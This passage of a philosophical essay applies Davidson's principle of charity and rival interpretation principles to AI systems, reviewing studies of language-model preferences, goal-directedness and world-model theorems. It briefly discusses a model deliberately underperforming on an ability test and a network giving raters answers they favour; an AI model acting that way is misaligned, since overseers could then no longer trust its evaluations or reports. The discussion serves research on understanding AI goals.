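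The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim about causes. In *Externalisms*, Davidson contrasts his view with Quine's, which tied the meaning of simple observation sentences to the stimulation of the speaker's nerve endings. On Quine's view, the world could be completely different while the stimulation stayed the same, and speakers would never notice. Davidson ties the meaning to the external objects themselves, such as rabbits. If rabbits regularly cause a certain belief, it is the belief that there is a rabbit, and it will usually be true.

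One difficulty is that mistakes can be regular too. Jackman considers a man walking down the street who typically takes drips from air conditioners for rain. If drips regularly cause his belief, it seems to be the belief that there is either rain or dripping water, so he is never wrong. The best reply is again to consider his other beliefs. He thinks that rain falls from clouds, and he would change his mind if he looked up and saw the air conditioner.

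### The omniscient interpreter

Even if all three premises are correct, the interpreter and the speaker might share the same false beliefs. Davidson answered by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world but has to work out what the speaker believes and means in the usual way. She must find that they largely agree, and since all her own beliefs are true, most of the speaker's must be true too.

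Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in 1985 that Davidson had shown only that such an interpreter could exist. If a world contains one, its inhabitants are mostly right, but we don't know that our world contains one. A defender can reply that the interpreter need not exist, because what matters is how she would interpret us if she knew all the facts. But this assumes interpretationism, the view that our beliefs are whatever an ideal interpreter would attribute to us. The lecture notes for Ankara University's *Epistemology II* identify the same step in Davidson's reasoning, from how an interpreter must understand beliefs to how beliefs must be.

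A further problem is that an omniscient interpreter would know every way in which people can be deceived, so she could explain many errors. Consider a brain that has always lived in a vat, where a computer gives it the experiences of an ordinary human life. On Davidson's view, its belief that there is a tree is about whatever regularly causes that belief, presumably some state of the computer, and is usually true. The brain is therefore mostly right, but only because its beliefs are about something quite different from what we would expect. Siantonas finds it more natural to say that the brain has many false beliefs about an external world.

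### Whether Davidson ruled out massive error

There is some dispute about how much Davidson meant to claim. In *The Method of Truth in Metaphysics*, first published in 1977, Davidson (2001) holds that error can be local but never massive. Lepore and Ludwig treat the impossibility of massive error as central to his philosophy. According to Ludwig, this impossibility follows if we assume that any speaker could interpret any other in any environment.

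This assumption is very strong. Suppose someone carries a sleeping farmer to a valley full of fake cows, fake trees and empty house fronts. When she wakes, most of her beliefs about her surroundings are false, although her neighbours at home would have no trouble understanding her. On this assumption, an interpreter who first met her in the valley would have to find her mostly right to interpret her at all. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, thinks the public nature of language supports only the weaker assumption that a language must work for communication in the circumstances where people actually use it.

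Jerry Fodor, reviewing *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* in the London Review of Books, asked why a radical interpreter should be able to understand every language. Someone might use a language only to work through her own inferences, and it isn't obvious that an outsider could learn it.

Davidson had already answered a similar criticism from Fodor and Ernest Lepore in "Radical Interpretation Interpreted" (1994). He said he had argued only that natural languages are open to radical interpretation, not that every language must be. He allowed that someone might have a private code that nobody else could break. This answers Fodor, but it weakens the case against massive error. If a radical interpreter can't interpret some believers, the rules she must follow don't show that those believers are mostly right.

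In his 1996 paper *Externalisms*, Davidson reaches a narrower conclusion by a different argument. A child learns the word "cow" by hearing it when cows are in view. For her, the word must apply to those first examples, even if her teacher has mistaken fake cows for real ones. So people cannot be generally mistaken about the features of the world they learned to think about in this way. They could still be wrong about gods, atoms or each other's motives. This is easier to defend than the claim that nobody could be mostly wrong about anything.

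### Triangulation and the choice of a cause

The argument from causes also needs a way to pick out the right cause. When someone sees a cow, her belief is caused by signals in her nerves, light, the cow, the farmer who put it in the field and, ultimately, the Big Bang. Davidson first said that a simple sentence is about the common cause of one speaker's uses of it. Quine asked him which of the many causes that was, and Davidson later admitted that he had at first overlooked how important a second person was.

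Davidson's eventual answer was triangulation, in which a belief is about the nearest shared cause, as when two individuals hide from a lion. He uses a lioness stalking a gazelle to explain why one creature is not enough. An observer who says she is responding to the gazelle relies on his own sense of what stands out in the scene. If a second lioness joins the hunt, he can look for something that makes both of them change course at the same moments.

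Ludwig objects that two creatures' responses usually have many causes in common. If two people are watching television on a sofa, the nearest common cause is the light in front of the screen. Further back are the screen itself, the cable box outside, the television station and perhaps an event in another country. The two people might be talking about the screen or about the event, and we cannot tell which just from the fact that their responses have common causes.

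Claudine Verheggen, whose version of the argument Ludwig discusses, agrees that shared causes are not enough. She thinks people settle what they are thinking about by talking to each other. Suppose two people come to a blackberry bush with no berries. One says they picked it bare last week, and the other says they have taken a wrong turn and this is a different bush. A person on her own could draw either conclusion and be right by her own standards, but two people who disagree have to work it out between them. Ludwig replies that they can do so only if they already have thoughts and understand what a mistake is. A solitary person who met those conditions could also discover her mistakes, since acting on them would often turn out badly.

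Ludwig also imagines that, by pure chance, exact physical duplicates of two friends come into existence on opposite sides of a desert island. Some bizarre interpretation might fit everything the first duplicate does as well as the natural interpretation, and a corresponding one might fit the second. When the two meet and talk, the bizarre interpretations should then fit together just as the natural ones do. If so, a second person does not remove the ambiguity. Ludwig doesn't prove that the bizarre interpretations would always match, but it is hard to see what about the meeting would prevent it.

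The people on the sofa may be mostly right whichever cause we take their beliefs to be about, because the light, the screen and the broadcast are all there. An interpreter who assumes that they are mostly right still wouldn't know which of these their beliefs are about.

### What anyone would believe in the agent's position

In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity as an alternative to charity. The interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires whose relations to each other and to the world are as similar as possible to her own. In practice, she asks what she would believe and want in the agent's position.

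In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher". The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man drinking a martini is in the garden, where Paul can't see him, and happens to be a philosopher. An interpreter who wants to make Paul's beliefs true will say that Paul is thinking about the man in the garden. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity will say that Paul has a false belief about the man in front of him, the one anybody else would form on walking in.

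The principle of humanity gives the better result here, and so does Davidson's policy of optimising agreement, because the glass explains the error. The two principles differ more when an agent's evidence is misleading throughout. Suppose someone put an adult's brain in a vat overnight and a computer continued its normal experiences. In its place, we would believe that we were still walking among trees. The interpreter should therefore attribute a great many false beliefs to the brain, and the principle of humanity sets no limit on how many.

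The principle also requires her to decide how much of herself to imagine in the agent's position. She might imagine having Paul's view of the room but keep her own knowledge of the guests, or she might set that knowledge aside too. She should clearly set it aside when interpreting Paul, but if an agent's senses and history are very different from hers, there may be little of herself left to imagine in its position.

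### Maximising knowledge

Timothy Williamson proposed in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that the interpreter should maximise the agent's knowledge, not the number of true beliefs. A man who thinks he can read people's characters in their faces might look at a woman and decide that she is generous, plays the cello and grew up by the sea. He is wrong about all of this, but by coincidence it is all true of another woman, whom he has never seen or heard of. If the interpreter maximised only true beliefs, the man's thoughts would be about the stranger. On Williamson's proposal they are about the woman in front of him, because he knows where she is sitting and what she looks like, but is in no position to know anything about the stranger.

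Siantonas discusses cases from M.G.F. Martin and Aidan McGlynn that this principle does not seem to settle, although we would expect it to. It certainly cannot decide between two interpretations if the agent has equal knowledge, or none, under both. Siantonas would instead choose the interpretation under which the agent has the best habits for acquiring knowledge. At a railway station, for example, reading the timetable is a better habit than listening in on the staff, even on a day when the timetable is wrong. Good habits can produce false beliefs in bad conditions, so he can say that the brain in the vat is mistaken about trees.

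Hattiangadi suggests that charity, humanity and the knowledge principle each seem to leave several interpretations tied, some of them bizarre, when used on their own. We also can't use them to infer an agent's desires without assuming something about how it acts. An agent that likes food and knows it is on the left may open the left door for that reason. But the bungler, which dislikes food and reliably takes the worse option, could know the same thing and open the same door.

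## The assumption that the agent is mostly rational

Most interpreters faced with the bungler, which dislikes food but walks straight to it, would look for another explanation. They assume that an agent's beliefs are consistent, that its preferences aren't circular, and that its actions fit both. This is the half of charity that concerns rationality. Davidson later called it the principle of coherence, and the half that concerns truth the principle of correspondence. The two principles can conflict, as the editors point out in Argumenta's issue on Davidson. If a woman runs for a train that left an hour ago, an interpreter can see her as rational only by attributing to her a false belief about the timetable.

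### Why Davidson treats rationality as part of having attitudes

Davidson compares preference with length. Suppose a surveyor finds that a red rod is longer than a blue one, the blue one longer than a green one, and the green one longer than the red one. She will conclude that she measured badly or that a rod changed size. She won't conclude that the rods' lengths really are ordered in a circle, because a property that could be ordered that way wouldn't be length. Davidson thinks norms such as consistency and transitivity play the same role for beliefs and preferences. He calls them constitutive, meaning that they help to define what a belief or a preference is. On his view, a creature that broke them everywhere would have no beliefs or preferences at all, rather than irrational ones.

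People do break these norms, as the music students did when they chose between records. Davidson allows for lapses that stand out against a mostly rational background. An experimenter who calls a student's preferences circular already assumes that the student can tell the records apart and picks the one he would rather have. But the comparison with length is weaker here, because measurements of length don't regularly come out circular. If real preferences often break a norm that helps to define preference, we need to know how incoherent an agent's choices can be before we can no longer attribute preferences to it.

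### Minimal rationality and human error

A perfectly rational agent would have no contradictory beliefs, but the American philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued in the 1980s that no real agent could make sure of that. Checking 138 logically independent beliefs with a truth table means going through 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak calculated that a computer could not finish in twenty billion years, even if it checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton.

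Nobody would have beliefs if having them required perfect rationality, but if it required no rationality at all, we couldn't use an agent's beliefs and desires to predict what it does. Cherniak's condition of minimal rationality falls between these extremes. An agent must take some of the actions that its beliefs and desires make appropriate, draw some of the useful inferences, and remove some of the contradictions among its beliefs. This condition is realistic, but it lets an interpreter infer much less from any single choice. A minimally rational agent could want the food, know where it is and still sometimes open the wrong door, so the interpreter can rely only on what it does over many choices.

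The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that people make errors too basic for rationality to be a condition of having beliefs. In a 1983 study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice. About 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. It can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet we have no trouble saying what these people believe. Stich also imagined a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents. We simply say that he got the sum wrong.

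One reply from defenders of charity is that people may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. This explains some of the answers, but when Tversky and Kahneman reworded the statement to exclude that reading, more than half of the participants still made the error. Dennett asked whether the lemonade seller, if he thinks that 25 minus 12 is 11, also thinks that 11 plus 12 is 25. He suspected that there is often no precise answer, because our descriptions of belief start to fail when the believer isn't rational.

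Stich's evidence is strong against perfect rationality but not against Cherniak's condition. Someone who gets the Linda question wrong has still understood the description, remembered it and tried to answer. Stich proposed that we can interpret people to the extent that they resemble us, including in their mistakes. This is close to the principle of humanity, and it helps us little with an agent whose mistakes are nothing like ours.

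### How any behaviour can be coherent

Coherence is also too weak a requirement. An agent with circular preferences might pay a cent to swap record *A* for *B*, another to swap *B* for *C*, and a third to swap *C* for *A*. It would end up with its original record and three cents less. Some AI safety researchers have inferred from arguments like this that highly capable AI systems will maximise expected utility, and so will pursue goals.

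Rohin Shah, a researcher in the field, replied in 2018 that every policy maximises the expected utility of some utility function. Take any policy and consider complete histories of the world:

U(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one the policy would take, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, the highest possible value. Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches, which maximises a utility function that assigns the highest value to exactly those twitches. This construction resembles the one with the greedy planner, in which the agent is rewarded for whatever it was about to do. The agent that lost three cents swapping records is also coherent if it values the swaps themselves.

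Coherence does rule out some behaviour if the agent cares only about which record and how much money it ends up with. But that assumes something about what the agent wants, which is what the interpreter was trying to find out. Capable systems may still have goals, but Shah's point shows that anyone who predicts goals needs a further premise, such as that training tends to produce agents that care about simple features of outcomes.

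The philosopher Robert Williams discusses a case in which the attributed beliefs are absurd as well. On a deviant interpretation, a person thinks nothing exists outside a small bubble around her, and she cares only about what happens inside it. Suppose she posts medicine to a friend abroad. On the ordinary interpretation, she has a credence of 0.9 that her friend will recover, and she values recovery at 10 and failure at 0, so posting the parcel has an expected value of 9. On the bubble interpretation, she thinks the parcel will cease to exist at the edge of the bubble, and she values that outcome at 9.

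The same method works for everything she does. The deviant interpreter sets the utility of each course of events inside the bubble to the average utility that the ordinary interpretation gives to the worlds where those events happen, weighted by the agent's credences. Everything she does and senses takes place inside the bubble, so both interpretations predict the same choices. If her friend writes to thank her, then on the bubble interpretation she had expected a letter to appear at the edge. Her beliefs on this interpretation are consistent, her preferences are transitive, and her actions maximise expected utility.

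### What it makes sense to want

To remedy this, Williams also requires substantive rationality, meaning that an agent's beliefs must suit its evidence and its desires must make sense. The woman remembers walking through places that are now outside the bubble, which is good evidence that they still exist. It makes sense to want a friend to get better, but not to want a parcel to vanish a few metres away. Lewis built a similar requirement into his principle of Charity.

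The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the example of a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. We ask what he wants it for, and if he sees nothing good about having it, we don't understand what he means by wanting it. Hurley argues in *Davidson's Debt to Anscombe* that Davidson adopted Anscombe's view that desiring something involves holding it to be good or desirable, just as believing something involves holding it true. On this account, an interpreter who attributes a desire must be able to say what the agent finds good or desirable about its object.

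For an AI system, the interpreter has to decide whose idea of a sensible desire to use. By human standards, it makes more sense to want the coin than to want to run right for no reason, so she would conclude that the CoinRun network wants the coin and is wrong about where the coin is. If the network only wants to go right, she will have missed the failure its developers were looking for because of her standard. She could instead expect a network to want whatever its training rewarded, but running right led to the coin in every training level, so this standard doesn't decide between the two goals.

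The requirement on beliefs is easier to apply, because she can look at the levels the network trained on and ask what they are evidence for. She has no comparable record for desires. She might use the requirement on desires only to rule out extreme cases, such as an agent that wants parcels to vanish, but an unfamiliar kind of mind might have desires that look just as pointless to us.

### Coherent answers from language models

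Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how coherent the preferences of 23 language models are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented the outcomes in both orders. They then gave every outcome *x* an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the following formula matched the model's answers as closely as possible:

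P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ uses the normal distribution to turn the difference in utility into a probability. If the fraction in brackets is 0, the model should choose each outcome half the time. If it is 1, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. These models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. They also found that GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

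In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale. Khan and colleagues used average ratings, so they did not recalculate the ten-to-one figure. A model might also have learned to give the neutral answer because it is respectable. Even so, the result means that nobody can infer from the forced choices alone how the model trades lives in one country against lives in another.

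### Order, wording and context

Models sometimes pick the same letter even when the options are swapped. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards, treats a choice that changes with the order as a response to surface form, not a preference. Mazeika and colleagues think that picking the same letter can express indifference. GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. It took the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000.

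This is good evidence for indifference in that example, since changing the sum would have made no difference if the model always responded only to the letter. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found something similar when they asked 12 models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected any that were worse in both respects. But how strongly they preferred an option depended partly on its position and on whether a third, plainly worse investment was added. These shifts changed the choice only when the model was nearly indifferent.

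Some effects of wording are harder to classify. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that, in shopping decisions, the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested usefulness. The largest increase, 248%, came when the purchase was a special treat instead of a routine one. This could be coherent, since a treat and a routine purchase serve different purposes. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised the rate by 36%, which is harder to justify this way. As with the music students, whether the model is inconsistent depends on which differences we count as relevant to its choice.

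*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain such inconsistencies. Seven models chose between every pair of items from sets of 50. If a model with one ranking and the usual kind of noise picks *A* over *B* 70% of the time and *B* over *C* 80% of the time, it should pick *A* over *C* at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one model sacrificed a male athlete to save a male executive, the executive to save an old woman, and the old woman to save the athlete.

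Chawla and colleagues often predicted a model's answers better by supposing that it switches between several internally consistent rankings. They suggest that models have plural preferences because they are trained on text from people with conflicting values. But some models also seemed to have several rankings of American cities by population. Conflicting values can't explain those, so several rankings may reflect unstable beliefs or different ways of guessing.

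These results do not directly contradict the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. A model can break the 80% rule without producing a full cycle, and the seven models were fairly small. In an experiment with 20 models, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (*AI Revealed Preferences*, 2026) also found fewer cycles in the more capable ones.

### From coherent choices to desires

A model's answers about parrots and paintings usually have no consequences, so Wang and colleagues required each model to do the task it chose. One choice was between sorting a list of words alphabetically and sorting a list twice as long. The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks like this than for creative ones such as writing metaphors, and the gap was larger in more capable models. They also preferred questions that would prompt the kind of writing they produce when they can write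 anything, and they avoided work related to real estate. Wang and colleagues see no obvious source in training for many of these preferences.

If the model does the task it chose, its choice is harder to dismiss as empty talk, but this doesn't show which desire is behind the choice. A model that dislikes sorting would choose the shorter list, and so would one that wants to sort correctly but expects to make mistakes in a long list.

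*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. The utilities fitted for seven models predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held out for testing. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country, if its work was judged the best.

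Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. Work done after an explicit instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model.

A model could want the outcome and still write no better if it didn't believe the sponsor's offer. The models did pay some attention to what the sponsor would fund, since their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with unsponsored work when the sponsor would fund something harmful. But they may have learned to respond badly to any mention of harm, whether or not they believe it will happen. The experiment therefore counts against the models having all three of a strong desire for the outcome, belief in the offer and competence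 in pursuing the outcome, but it doesn't show which is missing.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure belief separately. They gave four models medical cases and asked whether the patient was ill, with the option to defer. A model that says a patient is ill may think illness has a probability of only 0.25 but consider a missed illness four times as bad as a false alarm. The expected loss is then 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for saying "ill" and 0.25 × 4 = 1 for saying "not ill". Or it may think the probability is 0.6 and consider both errors equally bad, which makes the expected losses 0.4 and 0.6.

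To tell these apart, Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the probability in a separate conversation, then worked out which costs best explained its decisions. These costs accounted for 61% to 82% of each model's decisions. When the researchers added a probability to the prompt, even the model's own estimate, the share rose to between 85% and 100%, but the implied costs changed too. Adding a probability, which should have affected only the model's beliefs, also altered its apparent preferences.

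The method assumes that the probability a model reports is the one it acts on. Yamin and colleagues showed that random errors in the reports would hardly affect the results. But if a model consistently reported probabilities lower than the ones it acted on, the method would overestimate how much weight the model gives to avoiding missed illnesses.

Coherent stated choices show that a single ranking predicts how a model answers a certain kind of question. This is useful, and random answers would not fit a single ranking. But the ranking may belong to a character the model is playing, or it may not influence what the model does when nobody asks it to choose.

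### Not trying and not being able

When a model does badly at a task, it may not be pursuing the goal or it may lack the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

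In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement contains some random error. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates the height of a single block when that is its whole task. They then simulate which blocks it would pick if it measured just as carefully while building the tower. Two invented agents show how the score works:

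| | Random tower | Tower at full ability | Actual tower | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful measurer | 15 cm | 17 cm | 16 cm | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Poor measurer | 15 cm | 16 cm | 16 cm | 1/1 = 1 |

Both build a tower of 16 cm, but only the poor measurer does as well as it can.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on this task and three others that involved planning and building, using three to five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results but did not make it fully goal-directed.

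Gemini's note makes it hard to attribute its low score to a false belief that one measurement was enough. In other cases, a low score could still come from such a belief or from poor planning. Everitt and colleagues assume that a model understands how the smaller tasks combine into the larger one, and their records suggest that the models nearly always understood this.

They also assume that a model tries at least as hard on the small tasks as on the large one. A model that deliberately measured badly in the ability test would seem less able than it is, which would raise its goal-directedness score.

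The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring each block ten times. A model that gets 0.5 for building the tallest tower could be doing everything it can to build a passable one in as few steps as possible.

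## Trained networks whose picture of the world is alien or wrong

Engineers could infer a network's goals much more easily if they could assume that it is mostly right about its surroundings. If the CoinRun network knows where the coin is and still runs past it, it doesn't want the coin. Davidson defended this assumption for people partly by appealing to how they learn their first words, but a game-playing network has no words. The best defence for networks is that training rewards success and false beliefs usually lead to failure, so a successful network should have mostly true beliefs.

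Many philosophers have said the same about evolution. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, describe the default presumption that true beliefs help an organism survive and false ones do not.

### Why broad success requires accuracy

Success at one task is weak evidence of accurate beliefs, since an agent can collect every coin in the training levels just by running to the right. Succeeding at many tasks, or in many altered circumstances, is much harder without knowing how the world works, and two theorems make this claim precise.

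Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received an unfamiliar treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to treat them well she must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt model the environment as a set of variables that affect one another, and an intervention as a change made to one of them from outside. They prove that in almost all environments, if we know the agent's best decision under every intervention of a certain simple kind and every random mixture of these interventions, we can work out how all the variables that affect the agent's utility cause one another, and with what probabilities. We do this by changing the mixture gradually and noting when the decision switches. If the agent's decisions are slightly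 worse than the best ones, the errors in the recovered model are also small.

The theorem has four main assumptions:

- We know the agent's utility function.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place, and does well under all of them.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent's decision does not change the other variables that affect its utility. This excludes games like CoinRun, although Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem would extend to them.

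Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that act over many steps. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one place and then another. It can see the whole state of an environment that has finitely many states, obeys fixed probabilities and lets the agent get from any state to any other. For every goal with up to *n* stages, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy then determines an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and the estimate satisfies

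|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent handles goals of up to 101 stages half as well as the best agent, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. So an agent that can pursue long goals must have a fairly accurate model, even if it often fails.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses a simple version. Suppose a lever opens a gate with probability 0.7, and the agent must bet before ten pulls that the gate will open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A good agent chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is 6 or less and "at most *k*" when it is 7 or more. From this switching point, Nayebi's formula estimates the gate's probability of opening as 0.65.

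Later work has relaxed the assumptions. Nayebi requires good performance only on average, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows for agents that choose randomly and see only part of their environment. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

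These results are the strongest support for extending charity to networks, and they hold however the agent was trained. But they don't let an observer infer beliefs and goals together. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and that inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem covers the remaining case, which is deriving a world model from a policy and a goal. An engineer therefore can't use the theorem to find out whether a network is pursuing coins, because using it requires already knowing the network's goal.

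The theorem's procedure recovers how the environment really works, but Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent knows this or plans with it. They show that the same procedure would recover the agent's own world model if the agent acted almost optimally according to that model. That model could be false, so this version of the result gives no reason to think the agent's beliefs are true.

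### Distinctions that never affected success

Being accurate about things that don't affect success brings no reward. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues discuss a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs die if the water is too salty or not salty enough. If nothing else about the water matters to the frog, it gains nothing by distinguishing a pool that is slightly too salty from one that is not quite salty enough. Donald Hoffman and colleagues simulated evolution with a single goal of this kind, and perceptual systems that registered only how good or bad something was outcompeted the accurate ones.

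Berke and colleagues gave the simulated creatures several goals. If the frog also eats fly larvae that live in fresh water, it needs to tell fresh pools from very salty ones, although both are bad for its eggs. As the number of independent goals increased, the most successful perceptual systems became more accurate. This favours charity towards a language model trained on thousands of tasks, but not towards a CoinRun network trained on only one.

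The theorems have the same limitation. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only variables that affect utility. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals always depend on the very next step, even perfect performance reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. An agent might also treat a rare event as impossible, since for an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound in the earlier example allows an error of about 0.02.

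Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that we should judge an agent's world model one transition at a time. They prove that any imperfect agent of a certain simple kind will fall below any fixed standard of success on some sufficiently long goal. We can still show that an agent is right about the particular transitions its successes depend on. For example, an agent that reliably buys things online must be right about what happens when it logs in and submits its order, but it could be completely wrong about pages it never needs. This is a reasonable form of charity, though the interpreter must know which tasks the agent is trying to do and how well it does them.

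### Unfamiliar situations and useful mistakes

An accurate model can also fail outside the conditions in which it developed. McKay and Dennett imagine a computer that solves physics problems with Newton's laws. It gives the right answer for an apple falling from a tree and the wrong one for an apple travelling at close to the speed of light, although it hasn't malfunctioned. Similarly, a CoinRun network that expects the reward at the far right is correct in every training level but can be wrong outside them.

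More training of the same kind might not help. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model if its data don't distinguish that model from the alternatives. If two symptoms always appear together in a set of medical records, the records alone may not show whether one causes the other.

Training can even reward mistakes. If the human raters who score a network's answers share a popular misconception, the network will get more reward for repeating it than for correcting it. A false belief could be useful here, but it isn't necessary, because a network that had the correct belief and still gave the answers the raters wanted would get the same reward.

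McKay and Dennett draw a similar distinction when they ask whether evolution has ever favoured false beliefs for their own sake. They exclude cases in which an organism only acts as if something were true, and cases in which the false belief is a by-product of something useful. A car mirror that gives a wider view also makes objects look further away, and that distortion is a by-product. Of the candidates they consider, only positive illusions, such as people's flattering opinions of themselves, meet their standard. McKay and Dennett also hold that false beliefs are adaptive only against a broad background of true ones. That seems right for the network with mistaken raters, which can please the raters only if it is right about what they think. But an interpreter can't tell from this whether the network shares the raters' misconception.

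### Two models of the same patients

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer could predict an AI system in a new situation if the system's beliefs about the training environment were perfect. They assume the system behaves as if it had a world model and chose the action with the highest expected utility under it. The world model is a set of equations that give each variable's value in terms of other variables and hidden factors, so it also implies what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside. A belief is any probability statement the model implies.

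The system is grounded in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision there. If *V* stands for all the variables, *P* for the true probabilities when the system makes decision *d*, and P̂ for the probabilities in the system's model, then

P̂(V, given that the system does d) = P(V, given that the system does d), for every d

This is the strongest possible charity about truth, but only for the training environment.

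In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A patient's blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Patients come in five equally common types, and nobody can see a patient's type.

| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Outcome with treatment 0 | Outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
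| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment 1 works for three types and treatment 0 for two, so the system prefers treatment 1. Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug that fixes blood pressure at 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but the system has no experience of the other three types with this blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that agree with every entry in the table above and disagree about what happens next:

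| With blood pressure fixed at 1 | Types that do well with treatment 0 | Expected utility of treatment 0 | Types that do well with treatment 1 | Expected utility of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 0.2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 | 1, 4 | 0.4 |

A system with model A gives treatment 1, and a system with model B gives treatment 0. Model A is true in the example, so an interpreter who attributed as many true beliefs as possible would attribute model A to the system. She would have no good reason to do so, because a system with model B would have performed equally well throughout training.

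### When an observer can rule out a decision

Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. Their Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for weak predictability when an intervention fixes some variable at a value *z*. In the simplest case, the observer can rule out decision *b* if there is another decision *a* such that

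E(Y | a, z) × P(z | a) − [E(Y | b, z) × P(z | b) + 1 − P(z | b)] > 0

*Y* is the utility, which lies between 0 and 1. P(z | a) is how often *z* occurred by itself in training when the system chose *a*, and E(Y | a, z) is the average utility in those cases. The formula compares the worst case for *a* with the best case for *b*, where everyone who didn't already have the value *z* does as badly as possible with *a* and as well as possible with *b*. If *a* is still better, every grounded system will reject *b*. If no pair of decisions passes the test, then for every decision, some world model fits all the training data and doesn't rule that decision out.

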